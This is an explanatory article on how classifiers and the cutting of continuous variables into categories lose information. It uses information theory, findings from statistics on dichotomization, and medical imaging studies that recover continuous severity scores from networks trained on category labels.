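# How classifiers lose information about continuous inputs, and what their confidence hides

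## From a continuous input to a category: the parts of a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. It might label an email "spam" or "inbox", or a photograph "cat", "dog" or "chicken". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) contrasts this with regression, which answers "how much?" or "how many?" questions, such as how much a house costs. Many practical problems fall between the two. Age, brightness and the severity of a disease all vary by degrees, but people divide them into categories because categories are easier to record and act on. The continuous quantity behind the categories is the underlying variable, or x.

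Retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of babies born early, is one such problem. The abnormal growth of blood vessels in the retina varies continuously, but doctors usually record it as normal, pre-plus or plus. In *A generalized framework to predict continuous scores from medical ordinal labels*, Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2023) point out that severity can rise a good deal within one category, so a system that tracks only the category misses a deterioration that doctors might have acted on.

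A classifier can lose information about which category is correct, about where the input lies on the continuum, or both. Even a network that always gets the category right may give its user no way to tell a mild pre-plus eye from one that is nearly plus.

### The steps from input to label

A digital photograph of a retina is a long list of numbers, one or more per pixel. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, sums the products, adds constants (biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The vector of activations that a hidden layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input.

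The final layer turns the last representation into one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and need not sum to any particular value. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example with a four-pixel image, three classes and no hidden layers. Each logit is a weighted sum of the four pixels plus a bias, so the model has twelve weights and three biases. A deep network computes its logits in the same way, but from the last hidden representation instead of the pixels.

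The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. For logits o₁, o₂, … it gives class i the share

pᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / (exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + …).

*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) describes two operations that turn a network's scores, called logits, into probabilities. Exponentiation makes every score positive and stretches the differences between scores, and division by the total makes the results sum to one. Suppose a network gives logits of 1, 3 and 2 for normal, pre-plus and plus. The exponentials are about 2.7, 20.1 and 7.4, which total 30.2, so the probabilities are about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.

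*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines the chosen label as the class with the largest probability, and the confidence as that probability. Here the label is "pre-plus" and the confidence is 0.67. Softmax keeps the logits in order, so a programmer who wants only the label can pick the class with the largest logit without computing the probabilities.

With two classes the formula gets simpler. If the logits for "high" and "low" are a and b, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(a) gives the probability of "high" as 1/(1+exp(-(a-b))). This is the logistic function,

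s(z) = 1/(1+exp(-z)),

applied to the difference z = a - b. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at z = 0. Two-class networks commonly produce z directly, as a single logit.

Training sets the network's weights using labelled examples. A hard label names one category, so "plus" becomes the vector (0, 0, 1). A soft label gives each category a share, such as (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) when seven raters in ten chose "plus". Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a hard label is minus the logarithm of the network's predicted probability for the labelled class. The derivative of this loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the label. If the eye above has the hard label "plus", the derivatives are 0.09, 0.67 and -0.76, so a training step pushes the logits for normal and pre-plus down and the logit for plus up.

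This calculation accounts for severity only through the label, so two eyes at opposite ends of the pre-plus range have the same target vector. Hoebel and colleagues also observe that training treats all patients in a category alike, wherever they lie on the spectrum.

There is still a reason to read the softmax outputs as probabilities. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that cross-entropy loss, averaged over the whole population of cases, reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. This holds even with only hard labels, because training on similar inputs with different labels moves the output towards the proportion in which those labels occur. The classifier's score S is an estimate of Q, the true probability of a class given the full input. S can differ from Q because a real network has finite data and imperfect training. One test of the estimate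 is calibration, the agreement between the classifier's confidence and its observed accuracy.

### Measuring information with a coin and a die

Claude Shannon gave information a mathematical definition in the 1940s. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain it as a reduction of uncertainty: an observer who rules out half of the probability gains one bit. An outcome with probability p therefore carries log₂(1/p) bits, and the average over all outcomes is the entropy,

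H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

*A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (Effenberger, 2013) builds up probability from the standard examples of coins and dice. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0 bits, since tossing it gives no new information.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Imagine that someone throws a die behind a screen and calls out only "odd" or "even". Three numbers remain possible, all equally likely, and the listener still lacks log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This remainder is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), the average uncertainty about X after observing Y. The mutual information is the difference:

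I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = 2.58 - 1.58 = 1 bit.

Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent, is the same in both directions, and can never exceed the entropy of either variable. A label with two possible values can therefore carry at most one bit of information about any other variable, and a label with three values at most about 1.58 bits.

Pinkard and Waller note that specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits, and that the usual extension of entropy to continuous variables can be negative and changes with the unit of measurement. Mutual information avoids these problems because it depends on a ratio of probability densities, in which the units cancel. Learning that a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.5 rules out half of the probability, which is one bit, as with the coin.

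### Information about what?

A photograph of an eye reflects the lighting, the camera, the angle and the colour of the retina as well as severity. An observer might therefore hope to learn three different things from a network's output: the whole input, the underlying variable x, and the correct class. People who write that a network "discards information" do not always say which of these they mean.

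We can count the difference in an example with two dice, one red and one blue. Someone picks a die at random and throws it. The number stands for severity, and the colour stands for everything else in the photograph. The category is "high" for 4 to 6 and "low" for 1 to 3. An observer who cannot see the throw receives one report about it.

| Report to the observer | Bits about the whole throw | Bits about the number | Bits about the category |
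|---|---|---|---|
| The colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd or even | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| High or low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest, middle or highest within its half | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| The exact number | 2.58 | 2.58 | 1 |

Knowing whether the number is odd or even gives exactly one bit of information about it, and so does knowing whether it is high or low. But knowing whether it is odd or even is nearly useless for predicting the category, high or low, because an even number is high two times in three and an odd number is high one time in three. Knowing the number's place within its half gives more bits about the number than knowing whether it is high or low, but no information about the category.

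Class information is the amount of information a representation or an output carries about which category is correct (the last column of the table). Position information is the amount it carries about x, including differences inside a category. A count of bits is often not enough to describe position information, because it leaves out how far wrong a guess at x would be, and an error of one grade matters less to a doctor than an error of five. Position information can therefore also be measured by reconstruction accuracy, which is how close an observer can come to x from the output alone.

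### The data processing inequality

Let A be anything of interest, let B be some data that bear on it, and let C be the result of a computation on B that takes no further look at A. Then

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B).

This is the data processing inequality. An observer who hears "five" can work out "odd", but nobody can work back from "odd" to "five". Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, state it for a class, an input and a processed version of that input, and observe that it applies to a deep network, since each layer works on what the layer before it produced. (Where a network has shortcut connections that skip a layer, B has to include everything that passes forward, and not just the output of one layer.)

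The inequality holds whether A is the whole input, x or the class. So once training is over, no step from the input to the label can increase the information about any of the three. A step can reduce one of these amounts without reducing another. For example, replacing the exact number on the die with "high" or "low" cuts the information about the number from 2.58 bits to 1 bit but leaves the information about the category unchanged.

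The inequality limits how much information about the class is available, but a real learner may be unable to extract it. Turgeman and Tirer prove that a two-class classifier that knows the true probabilities never gains accuracy from processing its input first. They then study a classifier that has to learn from examples. Its two classes form round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space. It estimates the centre of each cloud by averaging the training examples, then assigns a new input to the nearer centre. For every finite training set with equal numbers from both classes, they find that the approximate error rate is lower after a processing step that reduces the number of dimensions while keeping the distance between the true centres. The step adds no information about the class, but it removes variation within the classes that had made the centres hard to estimate.

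*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes a more general problem with Shannon's theory, which assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Reversibly scrambling the eye photograph would preserve all of its information about severity in Shannon's sense, but a doctor could read nothing from the result. Severity can be easier to read from a late layer of a network than from the raw pixels without violating the inequality, because the layers have put existing information into a more usable form.

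### One number and two rules

We can show both losses with a classifier whose input is a single number, x. This number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the category is "high" or "low". The input includes no lighting or camera angle, so it is identical to the underlying variable, and we only need to distinguish position information from class information.

In the gradual version, the true probability of "high" is

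Q = s(10(x-0.5)).

At x = 0.6 this is s(1), so about 73 per cent of inputs at that point are "high" and the rest are "low". Two inputs with the same x can belong to different categories, so even a classifier whose score S equals Q everywhere will sometimes pick the wrong category.

The sharp version has no such uncertainty. An input is "high" exactly when x exceeds 0.5, so Q is either 0 or 1. The trained classifier outputs

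S = s(100(x-0.5)),

a steep curve that nevertheless has no jump in it. That is realistic. As *Dive into Deep Learning* explains, softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only when the gap between logits is infinite, which no finite setting of the weights can produce.

| x | Gradual: true probability of "high" (Q) | Sharp: true probability of "high" (Q) | Sharp: classifier's score for "high" (S) |
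|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.018 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| 0.40 | 0.269 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| 0.49 | 0.475 | 0 | 0.269 |
| 0.51 | 0.525 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 0.60 | 0.731 | 1 | above 0.999 |
| 0.90 | 0.982 | 1 | above 0.999 |

The scores in the table are for "high", whichever label the classifier picks. Below x = 0.5 the label is "low" and the confidence is 1 - S, so in the sharp version an input at 0.49 gets the label "low" with a confidence of 0.731.

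## What is lost when a continuous variable is cut into categories

Some information is lost before anyone trains a network, when a doctor writes "pre-plus" on a chart. Replacing a value with the interval it falls in is called binning, and we can calculate how much information it loses without reference to learning.

### Bits kept and bits lost

A label with K possible values can carry at most log₂ K bits about x, wherever the cuts fall, but the number of bits needed to specify x has no upper limit. Suppose x is spread evenly and an instrument records it in 256 steps. Each reading takes 8 bits, and a label that splits the range in half carries 1 of them. If a better instrument records x in 65,536 steps, each reading takes 16 bits and the label still carries 1. The loss grows from 7 bits to 15, although the label is as useful as before.

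Geiger and Kubin (2013), in *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems*, build their definition of information loss on this kind of refinement. They consider a function without noise that turns an input X into an output Y. They round X to steps of width 1/2ⁿ, call the rounded value X̂ₙ, and compare how much X and Y each reveal about it as the steps shrink:

L(X→Y) = lim (I(X̂ₙ;X) - I(X̂ₙ;Y)) = H(X|Y), as n goes to infinity.

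For x uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and a cut at 0.5, the first term is n bits and the second is 1 bit, so the difference grows without limit as n increases. Geiger and Kubin prove that the loss is infinite whenever the input is continuously distributed and at least one output value has a positive probability. Such an output value must come from uncountably many inputs, and no finite number of bits can pick out one of them. Any category that contains a nonzero share of the inputs meets this condition.

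Other functions of a continuous input lose a finite amount of information or none. Squaring a number whose distribution is symmetric about zero loses exactly one bit, the sign. A strictly increasing function, such as the logistic curve, loses nothing, because an observer with exact arithmetic can invert it.

Losses also add along a chain of functions:

L(X→Z) = L(X→Y) + L(Y→Z).

With the 256-step instrument, grouping the readings into 16 equal grades loses 4 bits, and merging the grades into two categories loses 3 more, for a total of 7 bits, the same as a single cut into two categories. If x is truly continuous, the total is less helpful because the first binning step already loses an infinite amount, so later losses don't change it.

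In *Relative Information Loss* (2012), Geiger and Kubin had proposed a relative measure for such cases, the share of the information that the function removes, H(X̂ₙ|Y)/H(X̂ₙ), again as the steps shrink. This ratio can distinguish some functions that both lose infinitely many bits. In one of their examples, a filter suppresses echoes by setting small signals to zero and passing larger ones unchanged. Its relative loss equals the probability that the signal falls in the zeroed range. By the same rule, a network unit that replaces negative numbers with zero has a relative loss of 50 per cent if half its inputs are negative.

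For binning, though, the relative loss is always 100 per cent. A cut into two halves gives (n-1)/n, a cut into 1,024 equal intervals gives (n-10)/n, and both approach 1 as n grows. Geiger and Kubin point out that finer intervals do not reduce the relative loss, although they keep reducing the squared error of a reconstruction. Neither of their measures distinguishes a yes-or-no label from a thousand-point severity scale, so a practical comparison needs a different measure.

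### How far off a guess must be

Mutual information distinguishes the two scales (1 bit versus 10 bits), but it doesn't depend on the distances between values of x. Reconstruction error does, and we measure it here as the average squared distance between x and the best guess of x from the label.

If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and is cut into K equal intervals, the best guess of x from its category is the midpoint of that interval. The variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared divided by 12, which is 1/12 for the whole range and (1/K)²/12 within one interval, so a fraction 1/K² of the original variance remains as error. Two categories leave 25 per cent, three leave 11 per cent and ten leave 1 per cent.

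Unequal cuts lose more information. A single cut at 0.9 produces a label with 0.47 bits of information and leaves 73 per cent of the variance unexplained, because nine inputs in ten share one wide category.

The loss also depends on the shape of the distribution. A median split of a normal (bell-shaped) variable z with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 replaces each value with +1 above the median and -1 below it. The split version also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its correlation with z is the average of their product. That product is the absolute value of z, whose average is √(2/π), or 0.80. The split version therefore accounts for 0.80², or 64 per cent, of the variance and leaves 36 per cent unexplained, compared with 25 per cent for a uniformly distributed variable. Both labels carry exactly one bit, but the normal variable loses more because it has tails, and the label cannot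 separate a value just above the median from one far out.

The factor of 0.80 also applies to correlations with other variables. If the average value of y rises in a straight line with z, and the correlation between y and z is 0.50, the correlation between y and the split version of z is 0.40.

### What statisticians found

Researchers often cut a continuous variable in two before analysing it, and statisticians have complained about this for decades. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) describes the loss in terms of wasted subjects. With the conventional 5 per cent test, a study of 80 people has a 78 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30. After a median split the chance drops to 57 per cent, the same as if the researcher had discarded 30 of the people and measured the other 50 on the original scale.

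Cuts away from the middle lose more information. Researchers often define "extreme" or "clear-cut" cases as those more than one standard deviation above the mean, and Cohen found that a cut there is equivalent to discarding about 55 per cent of the sample. His figures assume normal distributions, and he expected somewhat smaller losses in real data. He also acknowledged that a cut can raise the correlation when the true relationship is close to a step.

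Cohen wrote mainly about cutting an explanatory variable, whereas the labels in a training set are cuts of the variable to be predicted. His factor is the same in both cases because correlation is symmetric. When both variables are cut, he applied the factor twice. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) corrected this. If two normal variables with correlation r are both split at the median, their correlation becomes (2/π) arcsin r. A correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.26, close to Cohen's figure, but one of 0.90 falls to 0.71, where his rule would give 0.57.

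MacCallum and colleagues also showed that cutting variables into categories can create a spurious effect. They built a data set with two correlated predictors in which the second had a regression coefficient of zero when both were kept on their original scales. After they split both at the median, the second had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.02). The split had removed the differences within each half of the first predictor, and the second, because it was correlated with the first, still carried some of that information.

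Researchers sometimes defend a split by arguing that their scale is too crude to trust beyond "high" and "low". MacCallum and colleagues tested this argument with simulated measurements that contained random error. A median split lowered a scale's reliability, the squared correlation between a measurement and the true value, from 0.80 to about 0.51. The split adds rounding error without removing the measurement error, which can still put people near the median on the wrong side. MacCallum and colleagues also reviewed 958 articles from three psychology journals and found 110 that had split a variable, of which only 22 gave any reason.

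Medicine offers a worked case. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, reanalysed a trial in primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. They predicted the survival of 207 patients from several factors, including age and the level of bilirubin in the blood. With age and bilirubin on their original scales, the model explained 61 per cent of the variation in outcome by their measure. With both split at the median it explained 47 per cent. (They warn that the gap is slightly too large, because they chose the form of the continuous model using the same data.)

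The usual way to search for a better cut is to try every possible one and keep the one with the most significant result, but this raised the explained variation only to 49 per cent. Royston and colleagues add that the search produces false positives in roughly 25 to 50 per cent of cases instead of the nominal 5. The chosen cut was also unstable. They randomly split the patients in half 50 times and searched for the best age cut in each half. In 41 of the 50 splits, the cut was near 52 years in one half and near 65 in the other, so a patient of 60 would have been "old" in one and "young" in the other.

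Cutting a continuous variable into categories loses less information when the values already form separate clumps. *Checking assumptions*, a simulation study of sex and gender in health research, compared a male-or-female label with continuous measures such as hormone levels. Where the two groups overlapped completely, using the label reduced statistical power by more than half. The loss disappeared only where the groups were far apart and the measure was strongly related to the outcome. In that case, most of the difference between people is between the groups, so the label captures it. For the same reason, MacCallum and colleagues allow a split where separate analysis has shown that two distinct types exist, or where a count piles up at one value, as cigarettes per day does at zero.

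### The class information in the same cut

These figures all concern position information, or the use of x to predict another continuous variable. A cut can lose much less class information. In the gradual example from the previous section, where Q = s(10(x-0.5)), half of all inputs are "high", so the class has an entropy of 1 bit. The uncertainty left at a given x is the entropy of a coin that lands "high" with probability Q, which is 1 bit at x = 0.5 and about 0.13 bits at x = 0.9. The average over the range is 0.46 bits, so x carries 1 - 0.46 = 0.54 bits about the class, which is the most that any classifier using only x can provide.

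The best single label is "high" above 0.5 and "low" below, and it is right 86.3 per cent of the time. An observer who knows only the label must assume the same chance of error for every input, which leaves 0.58 bits of uncertainty about the class. The label carries 0.42 bits of information about the class.

The missing 0.12 bits come from the differences in Q inside each category. An input at 0.51 has a 52.5 per cent chance of being "high" and an input at 0.90 has a 98.2 per cent chance, but the label replaces both with the average of 86.3 per cent. (The same kind of averaging can occur within a calibrated score, where it produces grouping loss.)

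Finer categories recover most of the difference quickly. The table uses equal intervals of x in the gradual example.

| Number of categories | Bits about x | Variance of x left as error | Bits about the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 11% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 2 | 6% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.6% | 0.53 |
| No cut | no limit | 0 | 0.54 |

This fits with *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006), which says that several categories are generally better than two and that the loss of information can be quite small with four or five.

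In the sharp example, x determines the class, so it carries 1 bit about the class. A label cut at 0.5 carries the same 1 bit, so the cut loses no class information. The label still leaves a quarter of the variance of x unexplained, as in the gradual example, because that fraction depends only on where the cut falls and how x is distributed.

### When a label is enough

Doctors have practical reasons to categorise. Altman and Royston themselves accept that labels such as "hypertensive" are helpful in clinical practice, and *Categorisation of continuous exposure variables revisited* points out that clinical decisions are typically categorical, so doctors find results in the same form easier to read. Coarse codes also need few bits, and going by the table, a three-bit code would predict the class nearly as well as the full value of x.

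*Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a case study from a coronary care unit, argues that a continuous model can be unstable when only a few patients have the event of interest, and that thresholds fixed in advance on clinical grounds are then a reasonable compromise. These thresholds still remove information, but the researcher may not have enough patients to use it.

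A label can be enough for a single decision if the harm from each kind of error is fixed. Suppose that "high" patients in the gradual example need treatment, and that treating a "low" patient and missing a "high" one each do 1 unit of harm. The best rule is to treat whenever Q exceeds 0.5, which means whenever x exceeds 0.5. The label loses 0.12 bits of information, but a doctor who sees only the label makes the same decisions as one who sees x, and both average 0.14 units of harm per patient.

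If the loss from missing a "high" patient rises to 9 units, treatment is worthwhile whenever 9Q exceeds 1-Q, so the threshold for Q falls to 0.1 and the threshold for x falls to 0.28. A doctor who sees x can use the new threshold, with an average loss of 0.32 units per patient. A doctor who has only the old labels cannot tell which patients have x between 0.28 and 0.5. Of the patients labelled "low", 13.7 per cent are really "high", which is above the new threshold of 10 per cent, so the best remaining policy is to treat everyone, with an average loss of 0.50. Continuing to treat only those labelled "high" would give an average loss of 0.69.

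The sharp example has the same weakness, even though its label was perfect. If a medical panel moves the boundary for "high" from 0.5 to 0.6, everyone labelled "low" is still "low", but one in five of those labelled "high" now belongs in "low", and the old label doesn't show which ones. The old label carries 0.61 of the 0.97 bits needed to identify the new class, while x carries all of them.

One organisation may also need to cut the same scale in several places. The United States Armed Forces use established cut points on an aptitude test to decide who may enlist, which *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* cites as a proper use of cut points. The forces also pay recruiting bonuses to people who score very well. A file that recorded only "eligible" or "not eligible" would be enough to decide who may enlist, but it would not show which eligible people scored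 well enough for a bonus.

A commenter on *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a runner either makes the Olympic team or does not, but the coach does not relabel the stopwatch "fast" and "slow". For medical predictions, Royston and colleagues likewise recommend keeping age, bilirubin and the other measurements continuous, combining them into a continuous risk score, and dividing patients into risk groups only at the end. In the liver trial this gave four groups whose chances of surviving three years ranged from about 25 to 90 per cent. A hospital that has kept the scores can redraw the groups if the costs of treatment change.

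## Recovering a continuous scale from a network trained on categories

Many archives record only a category for each case. A hospital may have thousands of eye photographs, each marked "normal", "pre-plus" or "plus", but no record of how severe the disease was within each category. A network trained on such an archive can still produce a continuous score that agrees fairly well with experts' finer judgements. It is less clear how much of that agreement comes from ranking images correctly within a category.

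### What the labels hold back

Every input in a category has the same hard label, so training in the sharp example doesn't reward the network for giving an input at 0.9 a higher score than an input at 0.6.

Photographs with the same pre-plus label still differ, because a severe pre-plus eye has more abnormal vessels than a mild one. The images therefore contain information about severity, but something must also lead the network to put the eyes in the right order.

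Inconsistent labels can do this. In the gradual example, about 73 per cent of the training inputs near 0.6 have the label "high", against 88 per cent near 0.7 and 98 per cent near 0.9. No single label shows this trend, but the average loss is lowest when S matches these frequencies. Anyone who knows the formula for Q could then recover x from the score:

x = 0.5 + ln(S/(1-S))/10.

A score of 0.731 corresponds to a value of 0.6 on the continuous scale, and a score of 0.982 corresponds to 0.9. With unlimited data, a network trained only on the labels "high" and "low" could reproduce the whole scale.

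With realistic amounts of data, values of x are harder to distinguish by their label frequencies the farther they are from the boundary. If the gap between two frequencies must be twice its standard error, telling 0.50 from 0.55 takes about 130 labelled inputs at each value. Telling 0.90 from 0.95 takes about 2,300 at each value, because the frequencies there are 98.2 and 98.9 per cent.

In the sharp example, no number of labels would reveal the order of inputs within a category, because every input above 0.5 is labeled "high". Any order must come from the shape of the function the network fits. That function has no jumps, so the score must pass through intermediate values at the boundary. The curve in the example keeps rising after that, but a curve that didn't could also fit the labels. A network that scored 0.9999 at 0.6 and 0.9990 at 0.9 would put those two inputs in the wrong order,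 yet classify both correctly with almost the same loss. The right order is plausible because the function is smooth, but confirming it requires a test against finer measurements.

Medical labels probably resemble both examples. Doctors disagree most about cases near the boundaries between categories, so label frequencies change gradually there. They mostly agree about cases deep inside a category, so it is hard to tell from the labels where in the category those cases lie.

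### From class probabilities to a severity score

The simplest continuous score is the average category number, weighted by the softmax probabilities. For K categories numbered from 0,

score = 0×p₁ + 1×p₂ + … + (K-1)×p_K.

The eye in the opening section, with probabilities of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, scores 0.67 + 2×0.24 = 1.15. An eye with probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09 scores 0.85. Both are labeled "pre-plus" with a confidence of 0.67, so a doctor who received only the label and confidence could not tell which eye was closer to plus.

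Doctors already have a similar score. The review *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* describes how Redd and colleagues used a classifier to place babies' eyes on a scale from 1 to 9. Later studies found that the score corresponded with the location, stage and extent of the babies' eye disease.

The weighted average uses the order of the categories, but ordinary training ignores that order. If a normal eye gets a probability of 0.6 for "normal", the loss is the same whether the other 0.4 falls on "pre-plus" or on "plus". Ordinal classification changes the targets so that the order affects the loss. It replaces the three-way label with two yes-or-no questions, whether the eye is worse than normal and whether it is worse than pre-plus. A normal eye has the target (0, 0), a pre-plus eye (1, 0) and a plus eye (1, 1). The network has one output per question. The logistic function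 turns each output into a probability, and training adds up the two losses. Classifying a normal eye as "plus" gets both questions wrong, while classifying it as "pre-plus" gets only one wrong.

Matton, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression*, explain two versions of this method. OR-CNN gives each question its own output weights, so it can contradict itself by rating an eye more likely to be worse than pre-plus than to be worse than normal. CORAL prevents this by computing a single number g for the image and adding a different constant for each question:

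q₁ = s(g + b₁), q₂ = s(g + b₂), with b₁ at least as large as b₂.

Each image then has a position on a single axis, and the constants determine where the categories begin. The continuous score is the sum of the outputs,

score = q₁ + … + q_{K-1}.

This equals the weighted average when the underlying probabilities are the same, because "plus" counts towards both questions and "pre-plus" towards one. For the eye above, q₁ is 0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91 and q₂ is 0.24, which again add up to 1.15. Any difference in quality between the two scores must therefore come from training.

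Painchaud, Stym-Popper and colleagues (2024), in *Fusing Echocardiography Images and Medical Records for Continuous Patient Stratification*, built a network that outputs a position on the continuous scale directly. This position is a number p between 0 and 1. The network derives the probabilities of the K categories from the number of heads in K-1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and a second output controls how concentrated those probabilities are. They used p as a measure of the severity of hypertension in 239 patients. Across repeated trainings, p was consistent to within 5.7 per cent on average, which shows that the scale is stable but not that it is correct.

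### Testing the scores on medical images

Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, the peer-reviewed version of their 2023 preprint, compared several kinds of network on three collections of images. All the networks learned from ordinary category labels, and the test images had finer ones:

| Images | Training images | Training labels | Finer test |
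|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas, retinopathy of prematurity | 4,322 | 3 categories | 100 images ranked by five experts; 467 rated from 1 to 9 |
| Knee X-rays, osteoarthritis | 12,268 | 5 grades | 100 images ranked by three experts |
| Mammograms, breast density | 70,293 | 4 categories | 1,892 images measured by commercial software |

The researchers trained multi-class classifiers, ordinal classifiers with the CORAL loss, a regression network that predicts the category number, and a twin network that learns whether two images belong to the same category. The twin network scores a new image by the median distance between its output for that image and its outputs for ten reference images from the lowest category. An earlier study, *Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection*, introduced this use of twin networks and trained them only on whether two images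 were the "same" or "different".

The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they have no monotonic relationship. On the retinal images the plain multi-class score reached 0.84 and the ordinal score 0.91.

The plain multi-class scores clustered around the category numbers and stayed nearly constant over stretches of the experts' ranking where severity increased. Comparing the scores with the experts' 1-to-9 ratings showed the same problem. Eyes rated 1, 2 or 3 mostly scored near 0, although the experts could see differences between them. Scores for eyes rated 4 covered the entire range.

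The same network was excellent at the clinical task of separating plus disease from the rest. It gave a randomly chosen eye with plus disease a higher score than a randomly chosen eye without it 98 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the ordinal network. Two networks can therefore separate the classes almost equally well and still differ in how well they order the cases.

### Monte Carlo dropout

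Dropout sets a new random selection of activations to zero at each training step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Programmers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and passes the same image through the network many times. Each pass omits different activations and gives slightly different probabilities, which the program averages. Hoebel and colleagues used 50 passes and dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2.

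The sharp example suggests why this could reduce plateaus. Suppose each pass shifts the boundary randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging the shifted steep curves gives a gentler curve. The score at x = 0.6 falls from above 0.999 to about 0.84, and the score at 0.7 falls to about 0.98, so the two scores are now clearly different. At 0.9 the score is still above 0.999, so averaging helps mainly near the boundary.

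Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, had studied the method for a different purpose, to make a network's outputs more consistent. A network without dropout gave one photograph of a precancerous cervix a score of 0.01 and another photograph from the same visit a score of 0.98. Scores that vary this much within a visit can't be used to detect a small change in disease between visits. Across four medical tasks, Monte Carlo dropout lowered the rate at which a classifier gave different labels to two photographs from the same visit, by 7 percentage points on average. Repeatability stopped improving after about 20 passes, and training with dropout helped even with a single pass. Lemay and colleagues attribute the instability near class boundaries partly to training that rewards certainty and discourages intermediate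 outputs.

The table gives the rank correlations that Hoebel and colleagues found, first without and then with Monte Carlo dropout.

| Network | Retinopathy | Knee | Breast density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-class | 0.84, 0.94 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Ordinal | 0.91, 0.94 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.90, 0.91 |
| Regression | 0.85, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.88 | 0.91, 0.93 |
| Twin | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.92, 0.93 |

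Hoebel and colleagues conclude that networks which use the order of the labels outperform plain classifiers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that dropout helps. On the knee images, the type of network made little difference, and the ordinal network scored lowest. On the retinal images, the 95 per cent intervals for the plain multi-class score (0.84 ± 0.07) and the ordinal score (0.91 ± 0.04) overlap. With dropout, the multi-class network scored 0.94 ± 0.02, an interval that lies above the one without dropout.

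The paper reports very small p-values for many of these differences, but they come from t-tests on 500 resampled versions of each result. More resampling would shrink the p-values without adding any patients, so the intervals are the better guide.

The mammograms provide the most independent test, because the density software was not used in the labelling. The radiologists' labels had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured density. The labels predicted by the multi-class network with dropout reached 0.80, and its continuous score reached 0.90. The network could match the measured density better than its training labels did because errors by individual radiologists partly cancel over 70,000 images, and because the continuous score keeps distinctions that a four-way label removes.

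### Labels that say more

A soft label can carry the gradual signal in a single image. At x = 0.6 in the gradual example, a hard label is either "high" or "low", but a soft label giving the share of many independent raters who chose "high" would be close to 0.73.

Matton and colleagues combined soft labels with ordinal classification to grade damage to the vocal folds as normal, mild, moderate or severe. They had images from 214 people. Three surgeons had graded 151 of the images, and all three agreed on only 49 per cent of those. The classifier was trained to answer whether the damage was worse than normal, worse than mild and worse than moderate. The target for each question was the share of surgeons who had placed the image above that grade. If one surgeon says "mild" and two say "moderate", the targets are 1, 0.67 and 0.

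With these targets, the average gap between the network's confidence and its expected accuracy fell from 0.15 to 0.10, while accuracy stayed about the same (0.76 and 0.75). A plain classifier showed a similar improvement, from 0.17 to 0.10. Artificial soft labels, which spread some probability to the grades next to the surgeons' choice, did worse than hard labels, with gaps of 0.20 and 0.26. They encode the order of the grades but not which images the surgeons found difficult.

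CORAL did worst of the ordinal methods, with an accuracy of 0.55. Matton and colleagues suspect that the features separating normal from mild damage differ from those separating moderate from severe, which would make a single number g too restrictive. Their data set is small and they did not compare the outputs with a finer severity scale, so the study is better evidence that soft labels improve confidence than that they recover position on a continuous scale.

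*DisMix* (2026) builds similar targets for medical images. When four raters give grades of 3, 3, 4 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, the target is (1, 1, 1, 0.5). These numbers add up to 3.5, the raters' average grade. If an ordinal network matched its soft targets exactly, its continuous score would therefore equal the average grade.

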